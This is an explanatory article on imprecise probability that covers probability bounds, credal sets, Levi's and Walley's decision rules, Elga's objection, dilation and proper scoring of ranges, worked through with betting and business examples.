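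The plausible ranges are judgments too. Here they are used only to test a number, although some theorists treat such a range as the belief itself. If the café owner had overconfidently given a range of 0.62 to 0.68, she would have found no reason to investigate further. If a careful study would have led her to 0.58, she would lose an expected £2,000 by signing. Coupé and colleagues note that an expert's range may not make clear whether they are 90%, 95% or 100% sure of it, and the studies O'Hagan cites suggest that people's ranges tend to be too narrow. Very wide ranges are safer, but they make more inputs look important, so the analysis saves less work.

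The value of perfect information depends on the same judgments. The football bettor's range of 0.5 to 0.6 is centred on 0.55, although his current probability is 0.53. If his possible new probabilities follow a bell curve, the hour of analysis is worth about $110 when the curve is centred on 0.55 and about $170 when a curve of the same width is centred on 0.53, so he should treat the $150 estimate as a rough guide.

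Varying the probabilities also can't reveal a missing disease or connection. Henrion and colleagues conclude that identifying the right diseases, findings and connections matters much more than stating the probabilities precisely.

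## Giving lower and upper bounds instead of one number

The café owner used her range of 0.5 to 0.8 only to test her best guess of 0.65. She could instead have reported only the range. Betting prices give the ends of such a range a definite meaning.

The person who would pay up to £580 for a railway ticket that pays £1,000, but would not sell it for less than £620, has no single fair price. Her lower probability is the highest price at which she will buy, as a share of the prize, which is 0.58 here, and her upper probability is the lowest price at which she will sell, again as a share of the prize, which is 0.62. She does not trade at prices between the two. If the two prices were the same, she would have an ordinary exact probability.

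Her prices for one outcome determine her prices for its opposite. If she sells an "on schedule" ticket for £620, she gains £620 if the line opens late and loses £380 if it opens on schedule. Buying a "late" ticket for £380 has the same results, so she should be willing to do that too. Her lower probability for "late" is therefore 0.38, which is 1 minus her upper probability for "on schedule". As with fair prices, this works only if she values every extra pound equally.

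### Smith, Good and Walley

De Finetti assumed that anyone who refuses to buy a bet at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. According to the *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cedric Smith questioned this assumption in 1961 and allowed the two prices to differ. In the summary of his paper, Smith proposes to test the strength of people's beliefs by the odds at which they will bet. The resulting probabilities obey the usual laws but have no exact values and can only be placed within intervals.

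In *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, Smith (1977) explains that he changed Savage's theory because he thought most people would find its demand to rank every pair of options too strong. He showed that a very similar theory follows if they leave some pairs unranked. This suggests that Savage was too pessimistic when he expected that leaving pairs unranked would lead nowhere.

The mathematician I. J. Good also held that most subjective probabilities lie only within some interval. He is associated with the "black box" model of belief, which he discussed in 1962. In this model, a person has an exact probability function inside a box that she cannot open. She sees only the judgments that come out, such as "the railway is more likely to open on schedule than late". The encyclopedia's historical *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* doubts that Good believed in the exact function.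 He may have considered it only a convenient device for calculation.

The statistician Peter Walley turned these ideas into a full theory of statistics in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), which made the term "imprecise probability" popular. He started from buying and selling prices for all gambles, including those with many possible payoffs. Suppes, in *The Measurement of Belief*, had derived lower and upper probabilities by comparing events with standard ones instead of asking for prices.

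### Credal sets

A credal set is the set of all probability distributions consistent with a person's judgments. If she has said only that the railway's probability of opening on schedule is between 0.58 and 0.62, her credal set contains every distribution that assigns "on schedule" a probability in that range and the rest to "late". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. Her lower probability for an event is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and her upper probability is the highest.

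The set can contain more information than the bounds do. Halpern, in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, describes two bags of 100 red, blue and yellow marbles. We know only that the first holds at most 50 blue marbles and at most 50 yellow ones, and that the second holds equal numbers of blue and yellow. For a marble drawn at random from either bag, the probability bounds are 0 to 0.5 for blue, 0 to 0.5 for yellow and 0 to 1 for red. But a bet that wins £1 on blue and loses £1 on yellow has an expected value of exactly zero with the second bag, and anything from −50p to 50p with the first. The bounds for each colour don't capture this difference. Walley's approach does, because he also asks for the prices of bets like this one.

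### Levi's distinction

In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi distinguishes imprecise beliefs from indeterminate ones, so an interval can be read in two ways. If the belief is imprecise, each distribution in the set is a guess about the contents of Good's black box, and only one guess can be right. If it is indeterminate, the person may use any distribution in the set to calculate expected values, and there is no hidden correct one. Levi insists that someone who declines to give a number may know her own mind perfectly well, having reached "a very clear and cool judgment" that her evidence doesn't justify one.

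For example, suppose an urn holds 1,000 balls, of which 599 are red, 399 are black, and two are of a colour she hasn't been told. The proportion of red balls is then between 0.599 and 0.601. If 400 are red, 200 are black and 400 are of unknown colour, it is between 0.4 and 0.8. Questioning her more carefully wouldn't narrow either interval, because she lacks information about the balls. Levi would let her keep the intervals, but a strict Bayesian would still ask her for one number, perhaps 0.6 in both cases, since she has no reason to expect the unknown balls to be red rather than black.

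The choice between the two readings hardly matters for an interval from 0.599 to 0.601. If her belief about the railway is exact but poorly measured, her fair price for the £1,000 ticket is between £599 and £601. If it is indeterminate, she has no fair price, but she will buy at £599 and sell at £601. The café owner, who should sign her lease if the probability is above 0.6, faces an expected gain or loss of at most £100 either way.

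The distinction matters much more between 0.4 and 0.8, where the lease's expected value ranges from a loss of £20,000 to a gain of £20,000. If the café owner has an exact belief somewhere in that range, her own beliefs already determine whether she should sign, and it may be worth an afternoon of questioning to find out. If her belief is indeterminate, there is no exact belief to find, and she would do better to spend the afternoon learning about the railway.

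Sensitivity analysis fits the first reading, because the analyst treats the values in the range as candidates for one right number and then returns to a best guess. Someone with an indeterminate belief has no best guess, but she can run the same calculations to see which choices her beliefs allow.

Levi uses an example from Daniel Ellsberg to show that the two readings can also differ on which choices are rational. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person first chooses between $100 if a red ball is drawn and $100 if a black ball is drawn. She then makes a separate choice between $100 if the ball is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people prefer to bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second.

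No single probability for black fits both preferences. The first requires it to be below 1/3, the probability of red, and the second requires it to be above 1/3. So if these people have an exact but hidden belief, at least one of their choices goes against it. On Levi's account they have made no mistake, because black may have any probability from 0 to 2/3, each bet is better under some permissible distribution, and they need not use the same distribution for both choices.

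The pattern doesn't prove that people have indeterminate beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some experiments have found it less often than others, and that two economists explain it by suggesting that people may suspect whoever offers the bet of having arranged the urn against them.

### Eliciting bounds

An interviewer can elicit bounds with the same probability wheel, but must accept "I can't say" as an answer. The lower bound is the largest orange sector at which the respondent definitely prefers to bet on the event. The upper bound is the smallest sector at which he definitely prefers to bet on orange. By this method, the marketing man who bet on his machine at 35% orange and on the wheel at 80% has bounds of 0.35 and 0.80.

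The upper bound is so high mainly because the interviewer never tried 50%, 60% or 70%. Bounds like these describe only the bets that a person has agreed to so far, and Walley thought that most models of belief are incomplete in this way. An interviewer who wants to know whether the remaining gap reflects indeterminacy in the person's beliefs has to keep asking until further questions stop narrowing it.

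Danielson, Ekenberg and Paulsson (2018), in *Utilizing Surrogate Numbers for Probability Elicitation*, describe bounds from a real decision. A software team had to choose between rewriting its Prolog system in another programming language, C, and looking for a version of Prolog that could handle the system. The team put the probability that the C prototype would be ready on time at 0.67 or more. For Prolog, it put the probability of having only fragments ready on time at between 0.40 and 0.90, which left between 0.10 and 0.60 for the two better outcomes together, a prototype that was on time or slightly late.

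Danielson and colleagues also tried replacing the team's judgments with single numbers. One method used only the order of the outcomes, from most to least probable, and gave the bad Prolog outcome a probability of 0.52. Another also used the team's judgments of how much more probable one outcome was than the next, and gave 0.66. Both numbers lie well within the team's bounds, but the first method favoured Prolog and the second favoured C, so using either number alone would have hidden how open the choice was. The methods also assigned slightly different values to the outcomes, but the difference in probabilities is enough to reverse the result.

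### Checking bounds for consistency

Bounds can contradict each other. Suppose a person would pay up to £580 for the "on schedule" ticket and up to £450 for the "late" ticket. Someone could sell her both for £1,030, and she would get back only £1,000 whatever happened. To avoid a sure loss, her lower probabilities for outcomes that exclude each other must not add up to more than 1.

Some contradictions appear only when several bets are considered together. Suppose the line can open early, on schedule or late, and she would pay £700 for each of three tickets. The first pays £1,000 if the line opens early or on schedule, the second if it opens on schedule or late, and the third if it opens early or late. Buying any two doesn't guarantee a loss. But if she buys all three, exactly two will pay, so she spends £2,100 and receives £2,000. Halpern gives a general version of this counting rule that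 can identify every consistent set of lower probabilities.

Bounds can also be wider than a person's other judgments allow. Suppose she gives these:

| Outcome | Stated bounds | Bounds after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| On schedule | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Late | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Her upper probability of 0.6 for "late" means that she would not sell a "late" ticket for less than £600. But she would pay £100 for an "early" ticket and £500 for an "on schedule" ticket. If she bought both, she would gain £400 unless the line opened late, in which case she would lose £600. Selling a "late" ticket for £400 has the same results, so she has in effect already accepted that price. Her prices don't expose her to a sure loss. She has only missed something they imply, which a computer can correct.

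Theorists reduce these checks to a few conditions on the bets a person accepts. If she accepts each of two bets, she should accept both together, and she should accept any multiple of a bet she accepts. She should take any bet that is certain to win and refuse any that is certain to lose. The main result, stated in the formal supplement, is that her buying prices satisfy these conditions exactly when they are the lowest expected values over some set of probability distributions, called a credal set. Nau's *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* builds on Smith's work and discusses how to find and resolve inconsistencies in people's stated probabilities.

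### Combining bounds

For events that exclude each other, adding their bounds can give too wide a range. In the table, "early" and "on schedule" have upper probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, which add up to 0.9. But "late" has a probability of at least 0.2, so the probability that the line is not late is at most 0.8.

The probability that two events both happen depends heavily on how they are related. Suppose a railway and a tram line each have a probability of 0.5 to 0.7 of opening on schedule. If the two are independent, the probability that both open on schedule is the product of the separate probabilities, so it lies between 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

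If nobody knows how the two projects are related, the range is much wider. A single crew might be able to finish only one of them on schedule, so each could have a probability of 0.5 while the probability of both was 0. Or both might depend on the same delivery of rails and succeed or fail together, in which case the probability of both could be as high as 0.7. In general, if the events have probabilities p and q, the probability of both is at least p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q.

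| Probability of each event | Both, if independent | Both, if the relationship is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 0.599 to 0.601 | 0.359 to 0.361 | 0.198 to 0.601 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.25 to 0.49 | 0 to 0.7 |

In the last row, each event's range is 0.2 wide. The range for both events together is 0.24 wide if they are independent and 0.7 wide if their relationship is unknown. In the middle row, uncertainty in the third decimal adds little to the width. When the relationship is unknown, the range for both events is 0.403 wide, and 0.4 of that would remain even if each probability were exactly 0.6. Finding out whether the projects share a crew would therefore improve the answer more than refining the third decimal.

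The ratio between the upper and lower bounds grows as more events are chained together, even when the events are independent. If ten independent events each have a probability of 0.5 to 0.7, the probability that all of them happen is between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 35. The upper bound is about 29 times the lower one, compared with 1.4 times for a single event. If each event instead has a probability of 0.599 to 0.601, the upper bound for all ten is only about 3% higher than the lower one.

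Combining probabilities can also narrow the range. If the railway and the tram line are independent, the probability that at least one opens on schedule is between 0.75 and 0.91, a narrower range than for either line alone.

These calculations treat the events as independent under every distribution considered. That conflicts with Levi's requirement that a credal set include the averages of its members. If one distribution gives each line a probability of 0.5 and another gives each 0.7, their average gives each line 0.6 but gives both together 0.37, where independence would require 0.36. The difference is small here, but it means a person has to decide whether she is sure of the independence or only of the bounds.

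New evidence updates each distribution in a credal set separately. Suppose a successful test run is twice as likely if the railway will open on schedule as if it will open late. The run then doubles the odds of opening on schedule under every distribution. A range of 0.5 to 0.7 becomes 0.67 to 0.82, which is higher and slightly narrower. Halpern points out that the bounds alone do not generally determine the updated bounds, which is another reason to track the whole set.

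### Choosing between options

A person with a credal set has a range of expected values for each option, and the ranges often overlap. The most cautious rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Levi's rule is to keep every option that is best under at least one distribution in the set, and he calls such options E-admissible. If several remain, the person may choose among them by their worst cases. Walley favoured a more permissive rule, which is to discard an option only if the same other option beats it under every distribution.

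Suppes's bread distributor can apply all three rules. His best order falls from 900 loaves to 800 when the probability of rain reaches 5/9, and to 700 when it reaches 0.6. The table shows his expected profits for two ranges of that probability.

| Order | Rain 0.55 to 0.65 | Rain 0.57 to 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 700 loaves | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| 800 loaves | $20.75 to $21.25 | $21.05 to $21.15 |
| 900 loaves | $20.33 to $21.28 | $20.90 to $21.09 |

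The range from 0.55 to 0.65 contains both thresholds, so each order is best for some probability in the range, and neither Levi's rule nor Walley's eliminates any of them. Under the worst-case rule he should order 700 loaves, because the lowest expected profit from that order, $21, is higher than the lowest from either of the others. He would choose the same order if he used the worst-case rule as Levi's second test.

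If the probability of rain is between 0.57 and 0.59, he should order 800 loaves under all three rules, because the expected profit from 800 is higher than from 900 at every probability in that range. The highest expected profit from 900 loaves, $21.09, is more than the lowest from 800, $21.05, but these figures are for different probabilities of rain, and he has to compare the orders at the same probability. At 0.57, the expected profit is $21.09 from 900 loaves and $21.15 from 800.

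Levi's rule and Walley's can disagree when an option is a compromise between others. Suppose 800 loaves earned 20 cents less in either kind of weather. Ordering 900 would then be better than ordering 800 if the probability of rain was below 0.6, and ordering 700 would be better if it was above 0.56. Ordering 800 would never be best, so Levi would discard it. Walley would keep it for the range from 0.55 to 0.65, because neither of the other orders is better across that whole range. If the distributor were willing to toss a coin between 700 and 900 loaves, the coin toss would have a higher expected profit than 800 loaves across the whole range, and Walley could discard 800 too.

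The worst-case rule always gives an answer, barring ties, but its caution can be expensive. Suppose the probability of rain is between 0.1 and 0.61. The distributor would order 700 loaves, because 800 might earn an expected $20.95 instead of $21. He would give up a possible gain of $2.50 to avoid possibly losing five cents. The other two rules avoid this extreme caution but may leave him with several orders and no way to choose between them. Bradley accepts this in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, arguing that under severe uncertainty rationality may only rule some options out.

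An interval's position matters more than its width. If the distributor can say only that the probability of rain is between 0 and 0.55, he should order 900 loaves under every rule. That range is 275 times as wide as the one from 0.599 to 0.601, but the narrower range contains a threshold, so ordering 700 loaves and ordering 800 both remain options.

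## Objections to probability bounds and the replies

With lower and upper bounds, a person doesn't have to choose between 0.599 and 0.601, but she still has to choose the bounds. If her range for the railway is 0.4 to 0.8, anyone can ask why it doesn't start at 0.399 or 0.401.

### Ranges without exact ends

Someone who can't find one exact price for the £1,000 railway ticket is unlikely to know that she would pay £400 for it but not £401, and she would need two exact prices to give a range.

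Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, uses the example of finding a four-leaf clover tomorrow to illustrate the problem. The upper bound on the probability should be low, but 0.0001 seems no better than 0.00009. A person is clearly more confident that a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads will land heads than that they will find the clover, and clearly not more confident if the coin's chance of heads is 0. But no exact chance of heads marks the point where they become more confident in the coin. Rinard compares this with the word "tall", since no exact height marks the point where people become tall.

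Adding categories doesn't remove the exact boundary. On one reading of credal sets, it is definitely true that she is more confident in the coin if every distribution in her set agrees, and indeterminate if they disagree, which puts an exact boundary between the two cases. A theorist could add borderline cases of that boundary, then borderline cases of those, and so on forever, but an exact line would still separate the numbers that are borderline at some level from those that aren't borderline at any. Degrees of truth have the same problem, because there is an exact point where a statement stops being completely true.

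Rinard concludes that we must give up the idea that every number falls on one side or the other, and she proposes a more modest use of ranges. A range accurately describes a belief if the person is more confident in the event than in anything to which she gives a probability below the range, and less confident than in anything above it. For the clover, 0 to 0.7 and 0 to 0.5 are both accurate, but the second is more informative. There need not be a narrowest accurate range, because its end would be another exact boundary. This removes the problem but has serious drawbacks. Rinard acknowledges that her view requires a non-classical logic, such as one that doesn't treat every statement as either true or false, and that she hasn't worked out a full account.

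*Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) keeps exact bounds but treats a range as an imperfect model of a vague belief. If an urn of 100 balls holds exactly 30 black ones and the rest are red or blue, the probability of drawing blue is between 0 and 0.7. If it holds "about 30" black ones, the upper bound shouldn't be 0.7 or any other exact number. Lyon quotes the philosopher David Christensen, who points out that a map-maker can usefully give the latitudes where a lake begins and ends, although the lake has no exact edges.

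Lyon also describes a belief with a curve that shows how fully each probability belongs to it. His curve for rain is highest near 0.8 and falls gradually on both sides, so it has no cut-off. But its shape depends on exact numbers, and he admits that he can't justify setting one of them to 6 instead of 6.1. The curve therefore still has unjustified precision, now in the numbers that set its shape. Lyon accepts this because he considers the curve a model too.

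Lyon tested whether ranges are informative by asking 350 people about 30 future events, including economic news, album sales and the Academy Awards. Each person gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess. He averaged the best guesses, giving each a weight of 1 minus the width of the person's range. If Ann says 0.6 with a range of 0.58 to 0.62, and Bob says 0.7 with a range of 0.5 to 0.9, their weights are 0.96 and 0.6, and the average is 0.638 instead of 0.65. This weighting improved the Brier score by a mean of 7.6% over a plain average. Using the midpoints of the ranges instead of the best guesses improved it by only 4.8%, so both the range and the single number contained useful information.

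This is only one experiment, but it suggests that people's ranges are useful even if the bounds are rough. Moving one of Bob's bounds by 0.002 would change the average by less than 0.0001. The exact value of a bound can still change a decision. If the bread distributor puts the probability of rain between 0.57 and 0.599, he should order 800 loaves under all the usual rules. If his upper bound is 0.601, he should order 700 under the worst-case rule, but the lowest expected profits from the two orders then differ by only half a cent.

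### Turning down a sure gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact probability even when her evidence is vague, because a range can lead her to turn down free money. Many philosophers think instead that vague evidence calls for a vague belief, no matter how clever the believer is. Elga gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. It seems wrong to have an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and more natural to give a range such as 0.1 to 0.8.

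Suppose a person's probability for rain tomorrow ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers her bet A, then offers bet B immediately after she accepts or declines the first.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Suppose bet A wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. If p is the probability of rain, the expected gain is 15 − 25p dollars for A and 25p − 10 dollars for B. A is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and B if p is above 0.4, so anyone with an exact probability will want at least one of them. For someone whose probability of rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected gain is anywhere from −$5 to $12.50 for A, and from −$7.50 to $10 for B. The rules of Levi and Walley let her decline each bet, so she may decline both,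 even though taking both would guarantee her $5.

Elga assumes that she knows both bets are coming, that her opinion about rain doesn't change between them, and that she cares only about money and values every dollar equally. He thinks no perfectly rational person would decline both bets under these conditions. Levi accepts that his rule allows her to decline both. He thinks that forcing all her choices to fit the same distribution would make her judgments of probability too rigid.

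She could avoid the problem by betting as if her probability were 0.45, the midpoint of her range, and would then accept both bets. But a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would also have to be worth exactly $45 to her, and ranges were supposed to avoid that kind of exactness.

A better reply is that she should plan the two choices together. Declining both bets is worse than accepting both, whatever the weather, so she should rule that plan out. She may still decline A, as long as she then accepts B. Elga answers with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, Sally has declined A and is now considering B. In another, nobody ever offered her A. Her beliefs about rain and the money she could win or lose on B are the same in both situations. If she may decline B in the second, Elga sees no reason why she must accept it in the first. Declining it there might break a plan,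 but he finds a bare rule against breaking plans implausible.

Sally's case is persuasive if she considers B only once it arrives. She can also look ahead when she considers A. Suppose she follows the worst-case rule and expects to go on following it:

1. If she accepts A, declining B would leave her with a lowest expected gain of −$5, while accepting B would guarantee her $5. She would therefore accept B.
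2. If she declines A, accepting B would have a lowest expected gain of −$7.50, while declining it would leave her with nothing gained or lost. She would therefore decline B.
3. Her choice now is between a certain $5 and nothing, so she accepts A.

She needs no rule about keeping plans, because she will want to accept B when the time comes. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that for this reason his argument does not work against the worst-case rule, and credits the point to Teddy Seidenfeld and to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue against Elga that someone with a range can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not established his case.

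So Elga's bets show that someone who treats each bet separately can miss a sure gain, but not that everyone must have exact probabilities. The gain she misses is always less than the width of her range multiplied by the prize. If her range for the railway is 0.599 to 0.601, she might refuse to buy a ticket with a £1,000 prize for £599.50 and refuse to sell one for £600.50, and so miss a certain £1. With that range she would always miss less than £2, whereas with a range of 0.4 to 0.8 she could miss almost £400.

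### Evidence that widens a range

Elga adds that people who follow the worst-case rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. This can happen because evidence can widen a probability range, an effect statisticians call dilation.

*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives an example with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads with an unknown probability p, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Before anyone tosses them, the probability that they match is

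½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. If the first coin lands heads, they match only if the second lands heads too, so the probability of a match becomes p, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the first coin lands tails, the probability becomes 1 − p, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. An exact probability of 0.5 turns into the widest possible range whichever way the coin lands, and she knows this before the toss.

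Suppose a friend offers her a bet that wins £12 if the coins match and loses £10 if they don't. Before the first toss, its expected gain is exactly £1, so she should accept. Once she has seen the first coin, the lowest expected gain is −£10, so under the worst-case rule she should decline. If she could bet only after the first toss but could choose not to look at the coin, the same rule implies that she should pay up to £1 not to look. That seems absurd, because information about a coin should be harmless to someone who can ignore it.

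The widening is easier to defend than the payment. Her only reason for saying 0.5 was that the first coin is fair, and that no longer helps her once she learns how it landed. A match then depends only on the second coin, and she knows nothing about that coin. Nothing odd has happened within each distribution, since p and 1 − p average to 0.5. If she knew that p was 0.9, she would want to know how the first coin landed, because the probability of a match would become 0.9 or 0.1.

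Halpern considers dilation arguably acceptable in a similar puzzle about three prisoners. The authorities have picked one of them at random to be spared. Prisoner A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names B. If C is to be spared, the jailer has to name B. If A is to be spared, the jailer can name either B or C, and names B with probability q. After hearing the answer, A's probability of being spared is q/(1 + q). A doesn't know how the jailer chooses, so this probability, which was exactly 1/3, could now be anything from 0 to 1/2.

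The statistician Andrew Gelman presented dilation as a difficulty for methods that use sets of distributions. In his example, the world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler, and someone else tosses a fair coin. A witness to both reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. The problem is to find the probability of heads given this report.

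Let b be the probability that the boxer wins, and assume that the coin and the fight don't affect each other. Heads and a boxer's win together have a probability of b/2, and tails and a wrestler's win have a probability of (1 − b)/2. Given the report, the probability of heads is therefore

(b/2) / (b/2 + (1 − b)/2) = b.

Someone who knows nothing about such fights might let b range from 0 to 1. The report then widens her probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to that same range, so she can no longer say how likely heads is, even though she knows the coin is fair.

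*The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip, again* (Gelman, 2011) includes a question from a reader, Mike Grosskopf, who didn't see why uncertainty about the fight had to make the probability of heads uncertain. Under the formula, if the boxer were 99% certain to win, the report would make heads 99% certain too, and nobody would find that strange. When b is unknown, so is the probability of heads. Someone who expresses her ignorance by setting b to exactly 0.5 gets 0.5 for both events, which hides that she knows much more about coins than about the fight.

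*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) traces the difficulty to the relationship between the coin and the fight, which the problem leaves unspecified. That relationship can matter even when b is known. If b is 0.7 and the two are independent, the probability of heads after the report is 0.7. If they could be related in any way, that probability could be anything from 0.625 to 1.

Evidence can also fail to narrow a range. Lyon discusses a problem Rinard raised earlier, in which someone starts with a range of 0 to 1 for the hypothesis that every marble in an urn is green. She draws one green marble after another, but her range stays the same because no number of green marbles can raise a probability of 0.

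A slightly narrower range solves this, but the result then depends on which ends she chooses. Suppose either all the marbles are green or half are, and she returns each marble before drawing again. Each green marble she draws then doubles the odds that all are green. After ten green marbles, a lower bound of 0.01 rises to 0.91, but a lower bound of 0.001 rises only to 0.51. After 20, both are above 0.999. Her choice of starting bound is arbitrary, but it matters less as evidence builds up. Lyon replies to the original problem that someone with no evidence at all should have no degree of belief in the hypothesis, rather than the widest possible range. That is consistent with his view of ranges as models, but it leaves open how her first evidence should give her a degree of belief.

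### Probabilities for probabilities

Someone who can weight the probabilities in her range can avoid dilation. If she considers all values of p for the second coin equally likely, her probability of a match is 0.5 both before and after the first toss. This suggests replacing every range with a second-order probability, a probability distribution over the possible probabilities. But Max Woodbury objected to Savage that a person can average such a distribution into a single number, which seems to make the second layer redundant.

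For a single decision, a second-order probability distribution can be replaced by its average. The café owner's expected gain from signing her lease is 100,000p − 60,000 pounds when the probability is p. This is a straight line in p, so its average over any distribution depends only on the average of p. If she spreads her second-order probability evenly from 0.5 to 0.7, the average is 0.6. It is also 0.6 if she splits it equally between 0.5 and 0.7. In both cases her expected gain is zero, the same as for someone with an exact probability of 0.6.

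The spread matters when she gets new evidence. Suppose a new company is building the railway along with many other lines. She thinks it is equally likely to be a good company, which opens 70% of its lines on schedule, or a poor one, which opens 50%. If she hears that another of its lines opened on schedule, her probability that it is a good company rises from 0.5 to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or about 0.583. Her probability that the railway will open on schedule rises from 0.6 to about 0.617. If she hears instead that the other line opened late, this probability falls from 0.6 to 0.575. Someone who was certain that the company opens exactly 60% of its lines on schedule would stay at 0.6 in both cases.

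News about the other line is therefore worth something to her. If it opened on schedule, she should sign the lease, with an expected gain of about £1,667. If it opened late, she should not sign, and gains nothing. The probability of good news is 0.6, so the news is worth £1,000 before she hears it.

| Possible rates of opening on schedule | Probability for her railway now | After ten other lines open on schedule | Value of hearing about one other line | Value of learning the true rate |
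|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 only | 0.6 | 0.6 | £0 | £0 |
| 0.599 or 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.60002 | 10p | £50 |
| 0.5 or 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.693 | £1,000 | £5,000 |

If she has to decide now, she should make the same choice in all three rows. In the last row, she should put off the decision and look into the company's record, if that would take little time or money. She couldn't tell this from the single number 0.6.

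The table also shows that a second-order distribution can do some things that a bare range cannot. Halpern describes a coin whose probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. After 99 heads in a row, the evidence for 2/3 is overwhelming, but a set that contains both possibilities without weighting them still gives {1/3, 2/3} for the next toss. Someone who had started with even a one-in-a-million probability that the coin favoured heads would now be almost certain of it, because the 99 tosses would have multiplied the odds by 2⁹⁹.

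But a second-order distribution needs exact weights, and she may have no better reason for giving the good company a weight of 0.5 than for giving it 0.4 or 0.6. Adding a third layer to express doubts about the second raises the same problem, as Savage saw. She could put bounds on the weights instead. If she gives the good company a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, her probability for the railway is between 0.58 and 0.62. After ten other lines open on schedule, it is between 0.690 and 0.695. She can therefore use both methods together, with a second-order distribution to represent what she can learn and bounds to show which weights she can't justify.

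### Scoring a range

Checking a range against events is harder than checking a single number. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts a series of ranges as calibrated if the number of events is no lower than the sum of the lower bounds and no higher than the sum of the upper bounds. A forecaster who gives a 0.5 to 0.7 probability of rain on each of 200 days passes if it rains on 100 to 140 of them. A range of 0 to 1 every day always passes but gives no information. A range of 0.599 to 0.601 every day passes only if it rains on exactly 120 days, which has only about a 6% chance of happening even if the days are independent and the probability of rain really is 0.6 on each.

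A good scoring rule would discourage both empty ranges and false exactness. The Brier score makes honesty the best policy for single numbers, but it doesn't extend to ranges. Someone who reports 0.6 pays a penalty of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. The designer of a new score must decide what someone who reports "0.5 to 0.7" should pay:

- If the penalties are 0.15 and 0.35, a forecaster whose degree of belief is exactly 0.6 should report the range, because it costs her 0.01 less whatever happens.
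- If they are 0.17 and 0.37, a forecaster whose belief really is the range should report 0.6, for the same reason.
- If they are 0.16 and 0.36, the two reports always cost the same, so neither forecaster has any reason to prefer the honest one.

Every other pair of penalties also fails, because either someone with an exact belief can expect a smaller penalty from reporting the range, or some exact report never receives a larger penalty than the range does.

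Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, extended the Brier score to lower and upper probabilities. They also proved that no continuous rule that scores each forecast with a single number can be strictly proper for ranges. A strictly proper rule always makes the honest range better than every other report. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of this result to argue that the philosopher James Joyce can't keep two of his views together. He holds that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth, and also that a set of probability functions represents belief better than a single one.

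The theorem shows that a score of this kind can't always give people a reason to report ranges honestly, but it doesn't show that ranges are irrational. Two papers from 2025 explore other ways to give people that reason.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, start with a stricter requirement, that the honest range must score at least as well as any other report under every distribution in it. They prove that only a score that does not depend on the report meets this requirement. They attribute this to the forecaster's indecision, since a report may look better under one distribution in her range and worse under another. They solve the problem by having the person who will use the forecast tell her how to weigh the distributions.

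In their method, the user first announces that he will draw a point at random from the reported range and act as if it were the right probability. The forecaster then reports her range and is paid a share of what he gains. Suppose her honest range is 0.5 to 0.7 and he draws the point a quarter of the way up, which is 0.55. She is supposed to judge her prospects by that probability too. If she had reported 0.6 to 0.7, the same draw would have led him to act on 0.625, which is worse for her if the probability is 0.55. Only the honest range gives her the best result whichever point he draws.

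The method avoids the theorem by adding a random draw, but it depends on the forecaster adopting the user's weighting when she calculates her expected earnings. If she privately used the midpoint of her range instead, she would do best to report exactly 0.6. The user also needs a decision in which each probability leads to a different best choice, such as how much to bet. The café owner's lease wouldn't work, because she would sign it at every probability in either range, 0.62 to 0.68 or 0.65 to 0.9.

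Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) take a simpler approach in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*. They keep an ordinary score for single numbers but ask the forecaster for every number her decision rule would allow her to report, so her answer depends on the rule.

| Her probabilities | Levi's rule | Walley's rule | Worst-case rule, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
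| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
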